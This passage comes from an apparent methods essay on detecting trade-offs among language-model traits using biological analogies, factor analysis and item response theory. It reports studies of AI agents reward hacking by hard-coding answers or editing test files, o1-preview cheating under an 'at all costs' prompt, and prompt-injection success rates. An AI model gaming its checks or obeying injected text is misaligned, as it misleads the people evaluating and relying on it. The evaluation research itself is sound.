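It is better to look at all the traits together. If five traits each have a variance of 1, their total has a variance of 5 when they are unrelated and 0 when they share a fixed budget. A few dozen models would be plenty to tell these cases apart. *A Reassessment of Genetic Limits to Evolutionary Change* (Blows and Hoffmann, 2005) credits this example to the geneticist Dickerson, who described it in 1955. Every trait in a population can vary, and no pair need have a strong negative correlation, yet breeders may still be unable to improve all the traits at once. Blows and Hoffmann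 therefore define a constraint by a combination of traits, and ask whether the population varies in the direction that selection favours.

AI panels are very different from Dickerson's example. The largest difference among the chat models that Ren and colleagues studied was that some scored higher than others across all the ability tests. If these abilities share a budget, its size varies widely from model to model, and an analyst must remove that variation before the fixed-budget pattern can appear.

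### Two explanations for the same correlations

Removing the variation requires knowing what it is, and the scores alone may not be enough to work that out. Suppose five traits each consist of a general part *G*, the same for all five, and a specific part *T*:

$$X_i = G + T_i, \qquad T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + T_4 + T_5 = 0$$

*G* and each *T* have a variance of 1, and *G* is unrelated to the specific parts. Because the specific parts add up to zero, a model can only gain in one by losing in others. Any two of them therefore have a correlation of -1/4. For the traits themselves,

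$$\operatorname{Var}(X_i) = 1 + 1 = 2, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(X_i, X_j) = 1 - 0.25 = 0.75$$

and every pair has a correlation of 0.75/2, or +0.375. All ten correlations are positive, with a strict trade-off underneath them.

Now suppose there is no trade-off, and each trait is the sum of a common factor with a variance of 0.75 and an independent part with a variance of 1.25. Each trait again has a variance of 2, and each pair has a covariance of 0.75. If the scores are normally distributed, the two explanations give the same distribution of scores, and no statistical method can tell them apart from the scores alone, however many models are tested.

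Holding the average of the five scores fixed does not reveal whether there is a trade-off. It gives a partial correlation of -0.25 for every pair both in the trade-off version, where the average is exactly *G*, and in the version without a trade-off. When five numbers have to add up to a given total, some must be lower if others are higher, whether or not there is a trade-off. Garland and colleagues demonstrated a similar effect by generating random, unrelated numbers in a spreadsheet and converting them to percentages of their total. The percentages were correlated, and a biologist who saw this in real data might have taken it for a trade-off.

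An accurate measure of *G* that didn't depend on the five scores would settle the question. Holding the true *G* fixed leaves a correlation of -0.25 if there is a trade-off, and holding the true common factor fixed leaves 0 if there isn't. But if the measure had a correlation of 0.9 with the true value, the results would be about -0.05 and +0.10, and telling them apart would take hundreds of models.

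An experiment gives a much clearer result. If a developer raises one trait's specific part by 1 point while keeping *G* constant, the other four traits lose a total of 1 point in the version with a trade-off and don't change in the version without one.

The same ambiguity arises in a study of burying beetles, which raise their larvae on the carcass of a small animal such as a mouse. Pilakouta, Hanlon and Smiseth (2024), in *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality*, found that parents that stayed with their larvae for longer also lived somewhat longer afterwards. They suggested that these beetles had built up more resources beforehand, which could be masking a trade-off between care and survival. That is plausible, but the same result would appear if caring for larvae did not reduce survival at all. The researchers did not measure each beetle's resources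 directly or assign some beetles to provide more care than others. Treating every positive correlation as a masked trade-off would make the trade-off impossible to disprove with correlations, so it needs separate evidence.

### What biologists found when they looked

Biologists have looked for such evidence for decades, starting with correlations. Chang and colleagues collected 1,356 genetic correlations from animal studies published since 1995. A genetic correlation measures how much the genes that raise one trait also raise another. They expected genes for faster growth, earlier maturity, larger size or more offspring to reduce survival. Instead, the 543 correlations involving survival averaged about +0.19. The other 813 averaged +0.11, which was not clearly different from zero.

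Individual results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular species. For survival, Chang and colleagues' estimates imply that 95% of similar studies would find correlations between about -0.76 and +0.88. About nine in ten of the survival correlations came from laboratories, where animals can usually eat as much as they like. Chang and colleagues left out measurements taken under starvation, extreme temperatures or infection because these might mostly reflect stress. That was reasonable for their purposes, but a shared budget probably matters most in those conditions.

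Masking is common but not universal, and other biologists have found many negative correlations. Asplen reports a review by Tigreros and Davidowitz of 68 studies of flight and egg production in insects whose wings don't come in distinct long and short forms. The relationship was negative in 57% of the studies, absent in 23% and positive in 13%.

Birds provide the best direct test, because researchers can add eggs or chicks to a nest. *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis* combined 58 results from such experiments with 20 from birds with natural clutches. Among the undisturbed birds, a parent's odds of surviving the year were about 8% higher for each extra egg, while in the experiments they were about 5% lower. Neither effect was clearly different from zero, but the difference between them was highly significant. When the researchers measured the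 extra eggs as a proportion of each species' usual clutch, both effects were significant.

The Y model predicts this. Birds in better condition lay more eggs and survive better, so only an experiment reveals the harm of raising more young. But the effect was small. The researchers calculated that in most species a bird could lay more eggs than average and leave at least as many descendants, so the trade-off can't explain why birds of the same species lay different numbers of eggs. A developer could likewise uncover a conflict between two traits that hardly matters at the levels of training anyone uses.

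Some trade-offs appear only when resources are short. Douhard, Douhard and colleagues (2021), in *How much energetic trade-offs limit selection?*, describe Soay sheep, a wild population in which young males that breed are less likely to survive, but only in years when the island is crowded. Bliard, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting context dependence in the expression of life history trade-offs*, point out that most statistical methods estimate one fixed correlation for all conditions and so average the hard years with the easy ones. They built a model in which the correlation itself depends on the environment:

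$$\operatorname{atanh}(r_C) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C$$

Here *C* might be population density, and *β*₁ measures how much the correlation changes as density rises. In Soay sheep and marmots, the method detected trade-offs only in some environments. An AI evaluator could replace density with training compute to see whether two traits conflict only in models trained with little compute. But estimating how a correlation changes takes far more data than estimating the correlation itself, and biologists have decades of records on these animals.

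Experiments can also miss trade-offs. Blows and Hoffmann describe an attempt to breed fruit flies for larger eggs. Comparisons between populations and between species leave little doubt that fruit flies with larger eggs lay fewer of them, but in this experiment the number of eggs didn't fall. Worley and colleagues simulated breeding experiments and found one possible reason. Choosing the individuals with the highest value of one trait partly means choosing those that put more resources into reproduction overall, so the competing trait can rise too. The simulated experiments revealed the trade-off when individuals varied about as much in the early division of resources as in the later one, but could miss it when the early division varied much more. An AI developer could make the same mistake by training many versions of a model and keeping those that refuse the most harmful requests. If those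 versions simply had more safety training of every kind, over-refusal might fall as well, hiding the conflict between refusing harmful requests and avoiding over-refusal. To avoid this, the developer has to give every version the same total amount of training.

In other cases, biologists found the constraint only by looking at combinations of traits. Male fruit flies of the species *Drosophila serrata* attract females with a mixture of pheromones. Each pheromone varied genetically, but Blows and Hoffmann report that more than 99% of the genetic variation lay over 70 degrees away from the direction that females preferred. (At 90 degrees, a change makes no difference to attractiveness.) Very little of the variation was therefore in the combination that would have made males more attractive. A biologist looking at the pheromones one by one would have missed this and expected the mixture to keep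 evolving.

Biologists have tested such a prediction in guppies. Measurements of the males' ornaments had shown very little genetic variation in some combinations, and a later attempt to breed more attractive males failed. This experiment matters because little variation in a combination of traits doesn't prove that a constraint exists. Blows and Hoffmann warn that small samples, estimation errors or two measures of nearly the same thing can produce the same pattern. In an AI panel, it could also mean that no developer has tried for that combination.

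### When bigger budgets are split differently

The Y model assumes that the amount of resources an animal has doesn't affect how it divides them. Douhard and colleagues call this assumption "too restrictive", because species follow many different strategies. The assumption is also doubtful for AI developers. A large company may have a safety team that a small one can't afford, or competition may lead it to spend a larger share of its resources on capability.

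The effect on the correlation can be drastic. Suppose three developers have budgets of 8, 10 and 12, and the shares they spend on safety are 10%, 20% and 30% in some order:

| Budget | Safety and capability if richer developers spend a larger share on safety | Safety and capability if they spend a smaller share |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 and 7.2 | 2.4 and 5.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 and 8.0 | 2.0 and 8.0 |
| 12 | 3.6 and 8.4 | 1.2 and 10.8 |

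The budgets and shares are the same in both cases, and so is the trade-off. Yet the rank correlation between safety and capability is +1 in one case and -1 in the other. For small variations, the dependence adds an extra term to the covariance:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(A,B) \approx m(1-m)V - M^2v + M(1-2m)\operatorname{Cov}(p,R)$$

The extra term is zero when the average split is even and grows in magnitude as the split becomes more uneven. If A is safety and gets 20% of the budget on average, the term is positive when richer developers spend a larger share on safety and negative when they spend a smaller share.

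This objection undermines a rule that biologists often take from the Y model, that a positive correlation means budgets vary more than shares and a negative one means shares vary more. The correlation is still not a reliable test for trade-offs. If anything, it becomes harder to interpret, because it now also depends on how shares change with the size of the budget.

Evidence from farm animals also counts against the budget explanation. Breeders have made chickens grow almost five times as fast in less than fifty years, with plenty of feed available, but health and fertility have often suffered. Douhard and colleagues compared breeds and breeding lines and found little support for the view, held by many animal scientists, that this happens because productive animals spend too little energy on maintaining their bodies. Selecting animals to produce more from the same feed did generally reduce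 the energy they spent on maintenance, but it didn't harm their survival or later reproduction. A shared energy budget therefore doesn't seem to explain the side effects. If a safety trait gets worse as a model becomes more capable, the cause may similarly have nothing to do with a shortage of resources, in which case a larger training budget wouldn't fix it.

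## Choosing the traits, the tests and the models

Statistical analysis can't reveal a trade-off if the scores measure the wrong things. Before the analysis, an evaluator has to decide which traits to study, how to test each one, which direction counts as better, which models to include and how to run the tests. Writing these decisions down before seeing any scores reduces the risk of finding a trade-off that isn't real.

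### Naming the traits first

Chance correlations are likely when there are many benchmarks. Forty-eight benchmarks make 1,128 pairs. Even if no two benchmarks were related, a significance test at the 5% level would flag about 56 pairs, and roughly half of those would have negative correlations. An evaluator who picks out the most negative pair afterwards can usually think of a reason why those two traits should conflict.

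The list of traits should therefore include the relationships the evaluator expects between them. For example, models that decline more harmful requests may also decline more harmless ones, and neither tendency should have much to do with skill at mathematics. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should map these relationships before they build any test. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl introduced the term "nomological network" in 1955. Such a network connects a trait to other traits and to observable behaviour.

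Freiesleben gives the example of reasoning, which a leading theory of human abilities places among the broad abilities, above narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence and below general ability. A researcher who starts from this theory knows that a reasoning test needs several kinds of task and that its scores should be related to memory, while one who starts from whatever questions are available may cover only part of the trait. Likewise, a refusal test that only has questions about weapons is weak evidence of how a model responds to requests for help with fraud.

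It isn't clear that a theory of human abilities applies to language models. Freiesleben acknowledges this but thinks such a theory is a sensible place to start, partly because people who hear that a model can "reason" will understand the word in its human sense. There is no equally mature theory of refusal or sycophancy to borrow, so the expected relationships will be closer to guesses. Writing them down is still worthwhile because researchers can then use the scores to check whether they are wrong.

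### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The list should also separate capabilities from propensities. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program. A propensity is something it tends to do when it could do otherwise, such as exploiting a flaw in the program that grades its work.

A capability test should bring out the model's best performance, so the tester gives clear instructions, suitable tools and perhaps several attempts. A propensity test has to let the model choose what to do. If the tester asks the model to cheat, the result shows whether it can cheat and whether it obeys, but not how often it would cheat unasked. Propensity tests also need many trials because they estimate a rate, whereas one success can be enough to demonstrate a capability.

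More of a capability is normally better for getting a task done, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore model success with upper and lower limits on the propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) applies the method to more propensities and describes how it works. Each question has an interval on a scale from -3 to +3, and a model whose propensity falls within that interval would behave as desired. Researchers use system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request) to push the model up and down the scale. They score its responses against the intervals and estimate its propensity, *θ*.

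A simple curve of this kind multiplies two logistic functions, one for each limit:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b_l)}} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(b_u-\theta)}}$$

Here *b*ₗ and *b*ᵤ are the lower and upper limits, and *a* controls how sharply success falls outside them. Suppose five invented models differ in caution, the limits are -1 and +1, and *a* is 3:

| Caution, *θ* | -2 | -1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
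|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 50% | 91% | 50% | 5% |

Caution almost completely determines success here, but its correlation with success is zero. An evaluator who wants to use correlations should measure failures from too little caution separately from failures from too much, as paired tests of refusal and over-refusal do.

A propensity can also change a lot when the instructions change. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report that prompting for the top of the scale raised one estimate from -0.06 to 2.85, but another only from -0.71 to 0.91. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether to measure the model's default tendency or how easily a prompt can shift it. These are different traits, and a developer might improve one without improving the other.

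As with jailbreak tests, a model can pass a propensity test because it lacks capability, in this case by never finding the loophole in the task's grading. One remedy is to run a second version of the task that explicitly asks the model to find the loophole. If a model fails this version, its result on the original is not evidence about its propensity to cheat, and the evaluator can leave it out of that comparison.

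### Two tests for each trait

With only one test per trait, an evaluator can't separate the trait from the way the test measures it. Psychologists deal with this by checking that tests of the same trait agree with each other (convergent validity) and that tests of different traits agree less (discriminant validity).

In 1959 the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed checking both at once with a grid in which researchers measure every trait by every method. The invented grid below covers two traits and two formats. In the free-response format, another AI model judges the answers.

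| | Truthfulness, multiple choice | Refusal, multiple choice | Truthfulness, free response | Refusal, free response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Refusal, multiple choice | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| Truthfulness, free response | 0.55 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Refusal, free response | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | (0.85) |

The numbers in brackets are the correlations between two runs of the same test. They matter because a noisy test can't correlate strongly with anything else. If two tests each had a correlation of only 0.6 between runs, their correlation with each other would be about 0.6 even if they measured exactly the same trait.

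The two truthfulness tests correlate at a reasonably high 0.55. The two refusal tests correlate at only 0.30, and the bracketed values are too high for noise to be the main reason. In this grid, sharing a format makes two tests more alike than sharing a trait does. Tests of different traits correlate at 0.60 and 0.50 when they share a format, but at only 0.20 and 0.10 when they don't.

Shared format can conceal a trade-off. Suppose truthfulness *T* and refusal *R* each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of -0.3, and skill at the test format, *F*, adds to both scores. If *F* has a variance of 0.5 and is unrelated to either trait, then

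$$\operatorname{Corr}(T+F,\ R+F) = \frac{-0.3+0.5}{1.5} = +0.13$$

If the evaluator uses different formats, and skill at one is unrelated to skill at the other, the correlation is -0.3/1.5, or -0.20, even though the models and their traits haven't changed. With two formats per trait, the evaluator can search for trade-offs using pairs of tests that don't share a format.

A second method can be a different way of checking the same behavior, rather than a second set of questions. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave AI agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat by writing the expected answers directly into their programs or editing the test files. The researchers detected cheating with extra tests that the agents hadn't seen, an AI judge and a check for edited files, then compared these methods with each other and with human review. The judge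 was very good at spotting clear cases, and the extra tests added little.

### How well real benchmarks pass these checks

Most safety benchmarks have never gone through such a comparison. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models to see which benchmarks agree. Seventeen tested capability in four categories: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The other 39 tested safety in seven categories: refusal, over-refusal, bias, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and safety detection (recognising unsafe material).

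The researchers assigned these headings based on what each benchmark's creators said it measured. They then dropped eight benchmarks that didn't rank the models reliably. On four of these, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. The other four gave different rankings from HELM, an earlier benchmark study, apparently because models lost marks for the form of their answers. That left 48 benchmarks for the main analysis.

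Capability benchmarks under the same heading generally gave similar results, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Within refusal, bias and safety detection, many correlations were close to zero or negative. Two evaluators who pick different bias benchmarks may therefore rank the same models very differently.

Desai and colleagues checked this with answers to individual questions. They used the simplest form of item response theory, in which the chance that model *i* gets question *j* right depends only on the model's trait level *θ* and the question's difficulty *b*:

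$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula twice, once giving each model a single trait level for both benchmarks and once giving it a separate level for each. They hid 20% of the answers during fitting, then compared how well the two versions predicted the hidden answers.

Suppose a model has a level of 2 on a knowledge benchmark and -1 on a refusal benchmark. On questions with a difficulty of 0, separate levels predict an 88% chance of success for knowledge and 27% for refusal, while a single level of 0.5 predicts 62% for both. Two levels will predict the hidden answers better if many models are like this one, but the second level adds almost nothing if every model has similar levels on both benchmarks.

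Desai and colleagues measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. These are the average gains from using two trait levels:

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| Same capability heading | 0.012 |
| Same safety heading | 0.032 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.011 |
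| Ethics and any capability | 0.012 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

All the gains are small, partly because both versions estimate each question's difficulty, which alone predicts many answers. The differences between the gains are more informative. Separate levels helped nearly three times as much for pairs with the same safety heading as for pairs with the same capability heading. Knowledge and reasoning behaved like a single trait, and so did ethics and capability. An evaluator who looks for a trade-off between knowledge and reasoning is unlikely to find one with these tests.

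Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't show that they are badly made, because a concept may have several parts that needn't be correlated. They compare such a concept to the Apgar score, which combines five separate signs of a newborn's health. Bias might similarly include using stereotypes, treating job applicants unequally and writing insults. An evaluator looking for trade-offs can deal with this by splitting the concept into narrower traits and finding two tests for each.

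### Format and mislabelled tests

Some of the disagreement between tests comes from how they work. A model's rank for gender bias was closer to its rank for racial bias on the same benchmark than to its rank for gender bias on another benchmark.

Desai and colleagues then ran a regression across all pairs of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, predicting each pair's correlation from whether the two benchmarks shared a heading and whether they shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free response with an exact answer, and free response with an AI judge. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared heading. When they reduced the formats to two, AI-judged and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the heading coefficient fell to -0.058.

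This evidence for an effect of format is weaker than it looks. In these three groups, nearly all the refusal benchmarks use an AI judge and none of the reasoning benchmarks do, so a regression can't easily separate the effect of format from that of concept. Reasoning and comprehension tests may also agree because both reflect general capability, and the simpler regression would then attribute their agreement to format. Campbell and Fiske's design avoids this problem by measuring every trait in every format, but the existing benchmarks don't cover every combination.

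The rankings from the one multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with those from other multiple-choice tests, not with those from the other refusal tests. The benchmark also correlated at about 0.5 with two reasoning benchmarks. But in both cases, using a separate trait level for each benchmark predicted individual answers clearly better than using one level for both, with gains of 0.030 and 0.035. The format seems to matter, but this benchmark also measures something other than reasoning.

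The accuracy score on BBQ, the two-part bias test that Ren and colleagues examined, is a clearer case of mislabelling. It is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, yet it correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found a difference in average absolute correlation of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

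Even the ambiguous half partly tests reasoning. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score is the same either way.

The same check can also support a test's label. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, was much closer to other over-refusal benchmarks than to reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, with differences between -0.62 and -0.52. Evaluators can run this check on every proposed safety test before using the test to look for trade-offs.

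### Fixing the direction of each score

The evaluator should next decide which end of each scale is better. Tests such as WMDP, where a model does better by knowing less, belong with the capability tests, even if they appear in a safety report.

Direction also affects the item-level test. A single trait level can't describe two benchmarks if the models that do well on one do badly on the other. Desai and colleagues note this problem and say they reversed the privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores before comparing them with capability, but they don't report doing the same for over-refusal. The large gain of 0.062 for refusal and over-refusal may therefore come from one underlying trait, such as a general readiness to decline, with opposite effects on the two scores. To tell a single trait from two conflicting ones, the evaluator should fit the shared level with and without one score reversed.

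### Choosing the models

The panel should include different developers, sizes and training methods. Desai and colleagues used models from 31 families, and the open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Because models from one family tend to score alike, the researchers resampled whole families when they calculated uncertainty. They reached similar conclusions when they analysed the 27 models released before October 2024 separately from the 26 released later.

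If models differ enormously in size but hardly at all in training methods, size can hide a trade-off in the same way as unequal budgets. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the abilities researchers extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size.

Choosing models whose size and training vary independently helps separate the effects of the two. An evaluator might choose four developers, three model sizes from each and two training methods at each size, for a total of 24 models. Comparing models of the same size removes much of the effect of size, and comparing each developer's two versions at a given size shows what the training changed. This panel is still small, but it is more useful than 24 models in which all the large ones have had extensive safety training and all the small ones have had little.

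Few developers release such neat sets of models, and companies often keep the sizes of proprietary ones secret. The evaluator can at least record the developer, release date, size where known and type of training for every model. Near-copies of one model shouldn't count as independent evidence. The evaluator also shouldn't choose models because of their safety scores. Including only the safest large models and the least safe small ones would create the correlation under study.

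### Running every test in the same way

Small differences in procedure can change how models rank. Desai and colleagues gave models no worked examples and used a setting that makes answers more random, while HELM provided examples and used the least random setting. On ten benchmarks that both studies used, their scores had an average correlation of 0.74. On the four benchmarks that Desai and colleagues dropped for formatting problems, the average correlation was 0.25. With only three models compared, this is a rough check.

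The cause was often trivial. Some tests limited answers to 25 tokens (short pieces of text), and models used them up on an introduction. On one test, 52 of 1,000 questions included an instruction to answer with a single word, although the correct answer had two. Of the 53 models, 47 got all 52 questions wrong. An evaluator who looked only at the scores could mistake brevity, or ignoring an instruction, for reasoning ability.

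Wording matters even more for propensities. In *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a test of older models, OpenAI's o1-preview cheated or tried to cheat in 80% of runs when told to perform at all costs. Under four other prompts, the figure ranged from 0% to 38%. Models' results can't be compared if each model gets a different prompt.

Every model should get the same questions, system prompt, tools, number of attempts and judge. The evaluator also needs to decide whether to test each model alone or with its developer's filters. Either is reasonable, but mixing the two would credit some models with protection that comes from other software. A shared procedure can still favour certain models, so it is worth repeating part of the study with a second prompt to see whether the ranking holds.

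### A current set of safety profiles

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. iAfrica reports that it covers 17 benchmarks, including tests for prompt injection, ideological bias, manipulative "dark patterns" and reward hacking (exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task).

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, cheating 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, three more OpenAI models had the next lowest rates, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

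Google's models were the most resistant to prompt injection. iAfrica reports that attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate was 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

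Google's results don't show that it gave up honesty for resistance to attack, because they come from different models. Gemini 3.8 Flash did poorly on reward hacking, while Gemini 4 models did very well on prompt injection. To show a trade-off, the same models would have to do well on one test and poorly on the other. Anthropic's models did well on both, and iAfrica lists Nvidia and Moonshot among the worst for reward hacking too, so developers that do well on one kind of safety seem to do well on the other, though differences in budget could also produce this pattern.

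The small differences at the top also deserve caution. If each of the 25 scenarios were run once, a single instance of cheating would give a rate of 4%, so a rate of 0.8% must come from repeated runs. Repetition makes the estimate for those scenarios more precise, but it doesn't show how the model would behave in other kinds of scenarios. The gaps between 0.8% and more than 50% are much harder to dismiss.

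Gray Swan also has business ties to companies it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among Gray Swan's customers, and reports that Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the benchmarks and still did badly, which is some evidence against favouritism. Customers may also have trained their models to resist attacks that Gray Swan found for them. If its public tests use similar attacks, those models could score better there than against attackers with different methods. A second prompt-injection test from an unconnected group, run on the same models, would help to show whether this is happening.

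## Separating general capability from the other dimensions

Some models do better than others on nearly everything, which can hide a trade-off between two traits. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed in the early 1900s to study mental abilities, can separate this general difference from the other ways models differ.

### Factor analysis step by step

Suppose an evaluator gives 100 invented models six tests: mathematics, coding, two tests of refusing harmful requests and two tests of answering harmless ones. Higher is better on all six. The first step is to correlate every test with every other:

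| | Mathematics | Coding | Refusal A | Refusal B | Harmless A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.72 | | | | |
| Refusal A | 0.63 | 0.56 | | | |
| Refusal B | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.78 | | |
| Harmless A | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.06 | |
| Harmless B | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.72 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, so nothing here looks like a trade-off.

The next step is to explain these correlations with a few unobserved factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, applied the method to 60 language models and 44 tasks. In their model, each standardised score is a weighted sum of the factors plus a part specific to that test. With two factors, model *i*'s score on test *j* is

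$$z_{ij} = \lambda_{j1}F_{i1} + \lambda_{j2}F_{i2} + e_{ij}$$

The weights *λ* are called loadings. If the factors are unrelated to each other, a loading is the correlation between a test and a factor, and the correlation between two tests is

$$r_{jk} = \lambda_{j1}\lambda_{k1} + \lambda_{j2}\lambda_{k2}$$

A computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. These loadings reproduce the invented ones exactly:

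| Test | General factor | Second factor | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.9 | 0 | 81% |
| Coding | 0.8 | 0 | 64% |
| Refusal A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 85% |
| Refusal B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 72% |
| Harmless A | 0.7 | -0.6 | 85% |
| Harmless B | 0.6 | -0.5 | 61% |

The general factor alone would give Refusal A and Harmless A a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The second factor contributes 0.6 × (-0.6), or -0.36, which leaves 0.13. The last column is the sum of each test's squared loadings. The rest of a test's variance is noise or something that no other test measures. Maimon and colleagues prefer factor analysis because principal component analysis mixes this leftover variance with the shared part.

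A model that is high on the second factor refuses more requests, both harmful and harmless, so the factor could reasonably be called "strictness". Among models with the same general level, the stricter ones do better on the refusal tests and worse on the harmless ones. But the signs of the loadings depend on how the evaluator scores the tests. If the harmless tests counted wrongful refusals instead of answers, all four loadings on strictness would be positive, even though the conflict would be the same.

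The analyst also has to choose how many factors to keep. Each component of the correlation matrix has an eigenvalue, which is the amount of variance that component accounts for when each test contributes a variance of 1. Here the eigenvalues are 3.40, 1.57 and four values below 0.4. Parallel analysis compares them with the eigenvalues of random tables of the same size. With 100 models and six unrelated tests, the first eigenvalue is rarely above about 1.5 and the second is rarely above about 1.3, so the analyst would keep two factors.

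Analysts can also check the factor model with measures of fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures how far the model's predicted correlations are from the observed ones, adjusted for the model's complexity. By convention, a value below 0.06 indicates a close fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one that assumes the tests are unrelated, and analysts usually want it above 0.95.

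The last step, rotation, can make a trade-off disappear from view. Loadings are not unique, just as a surveyor can describe the same town with a map grid that runs north or one that runs north-east. Turning the two factors by 45 degrees gives:

| Test | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Coding | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Refusal A | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Refusal B | 0.85 | 0 |
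| Harmless A | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| Harmless B | 0.07 | 0.78 |

These loadings reproduce the fifteen correlations just as well, but none of them is negative. The factors now appear to be two separate traits, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and mathematics and coding load equally on both. Analysts normally choose a rotation in which each test loads on as few factors as possible, because such factors are easier to name. Some methods keep the factors uncorrelated and others, such as oblimin, let them correlate, but none is designed to find trade-offs. An analyst who wants to find a trade-off hidden by general ability should choose the rotation in which mathematics and coding load on only one factor.

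### Estimating a trait from single answers

Factor analysis needs a score for each model on each test, and the obvious choice is the share of questions it passes. Item response theory gives a better estimate by taking into account which questions those were. The simplest version, which Desai and colleagues used, allows questions to differ only in difficulty. The two-parameter version adds a discrimination, *a*:

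$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

As before, *θ* is a model's trait level and *b* is a question's difficulty. Discrimination, *a*, measures how sharply a question separates models near that difficulty. If *b* is 0 and *a* is 2, a model with *θ* = -1 has a 12% chance of passing and a model with *θ* = +1 has an 88% chance. If *a* is only 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, so the answer is much weaker evidence of the model's trait level.

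Raw pass rates are misleading when models answer different questions. Suppose one model passes 73% of a set of easy questions (difficulty -1) and another passes 50% of a set of hard ones (difficulty +1). If every question has a discrimination of 1, the first model's trait level is 0 and the second's is 1, even though the second has the lower pass rate.

Even when two models answer the same questions, they can have equal pass rates but different trait levels. Suppose a test has four questions of difficulty 0, two with a discrimination of 2 and two with a discrimination of 0.5. One model passes only the two high-discrimination questions, and another passes only the two low-discrimination ones. Both pass 50%, but if trait levels in the panel have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best estimates of their trait levels are about 0.5 for the first model and -0.5 for the second.

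Trait levels also help reveal when a model isn't behaving normally. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) told models to be extra cautious on some questions of a refusal test. The resulting pattern of answers was improbable for any single trait level, and the researchers caught at least 80% of such runs while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. They caught far fewer when the models were cautious on every question, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a higher trait level.

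The method's weakness is that it estimates many numbers from few models. If a question happens to divide the panel perfectly, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their panel in half, picked the 25 most discriminating questions in one half and checked them in the other. On one benchmark, these questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Pulling extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

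### Three dimensions in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. Of these models, 169 answered every benchmark and 134 also had a valid score on every question the researchers kept. They estimated one trait level per benchmark for each of the 134 models, then ran a factor analysis on the resulting table:

| Factors | Variance explained | Fit |
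|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | RMSEA 0.32, very poor |
| 2 | 69% | CFI 0.88, below the usual standard |
| 3 | 77% | CFI 0.97, acceptable |

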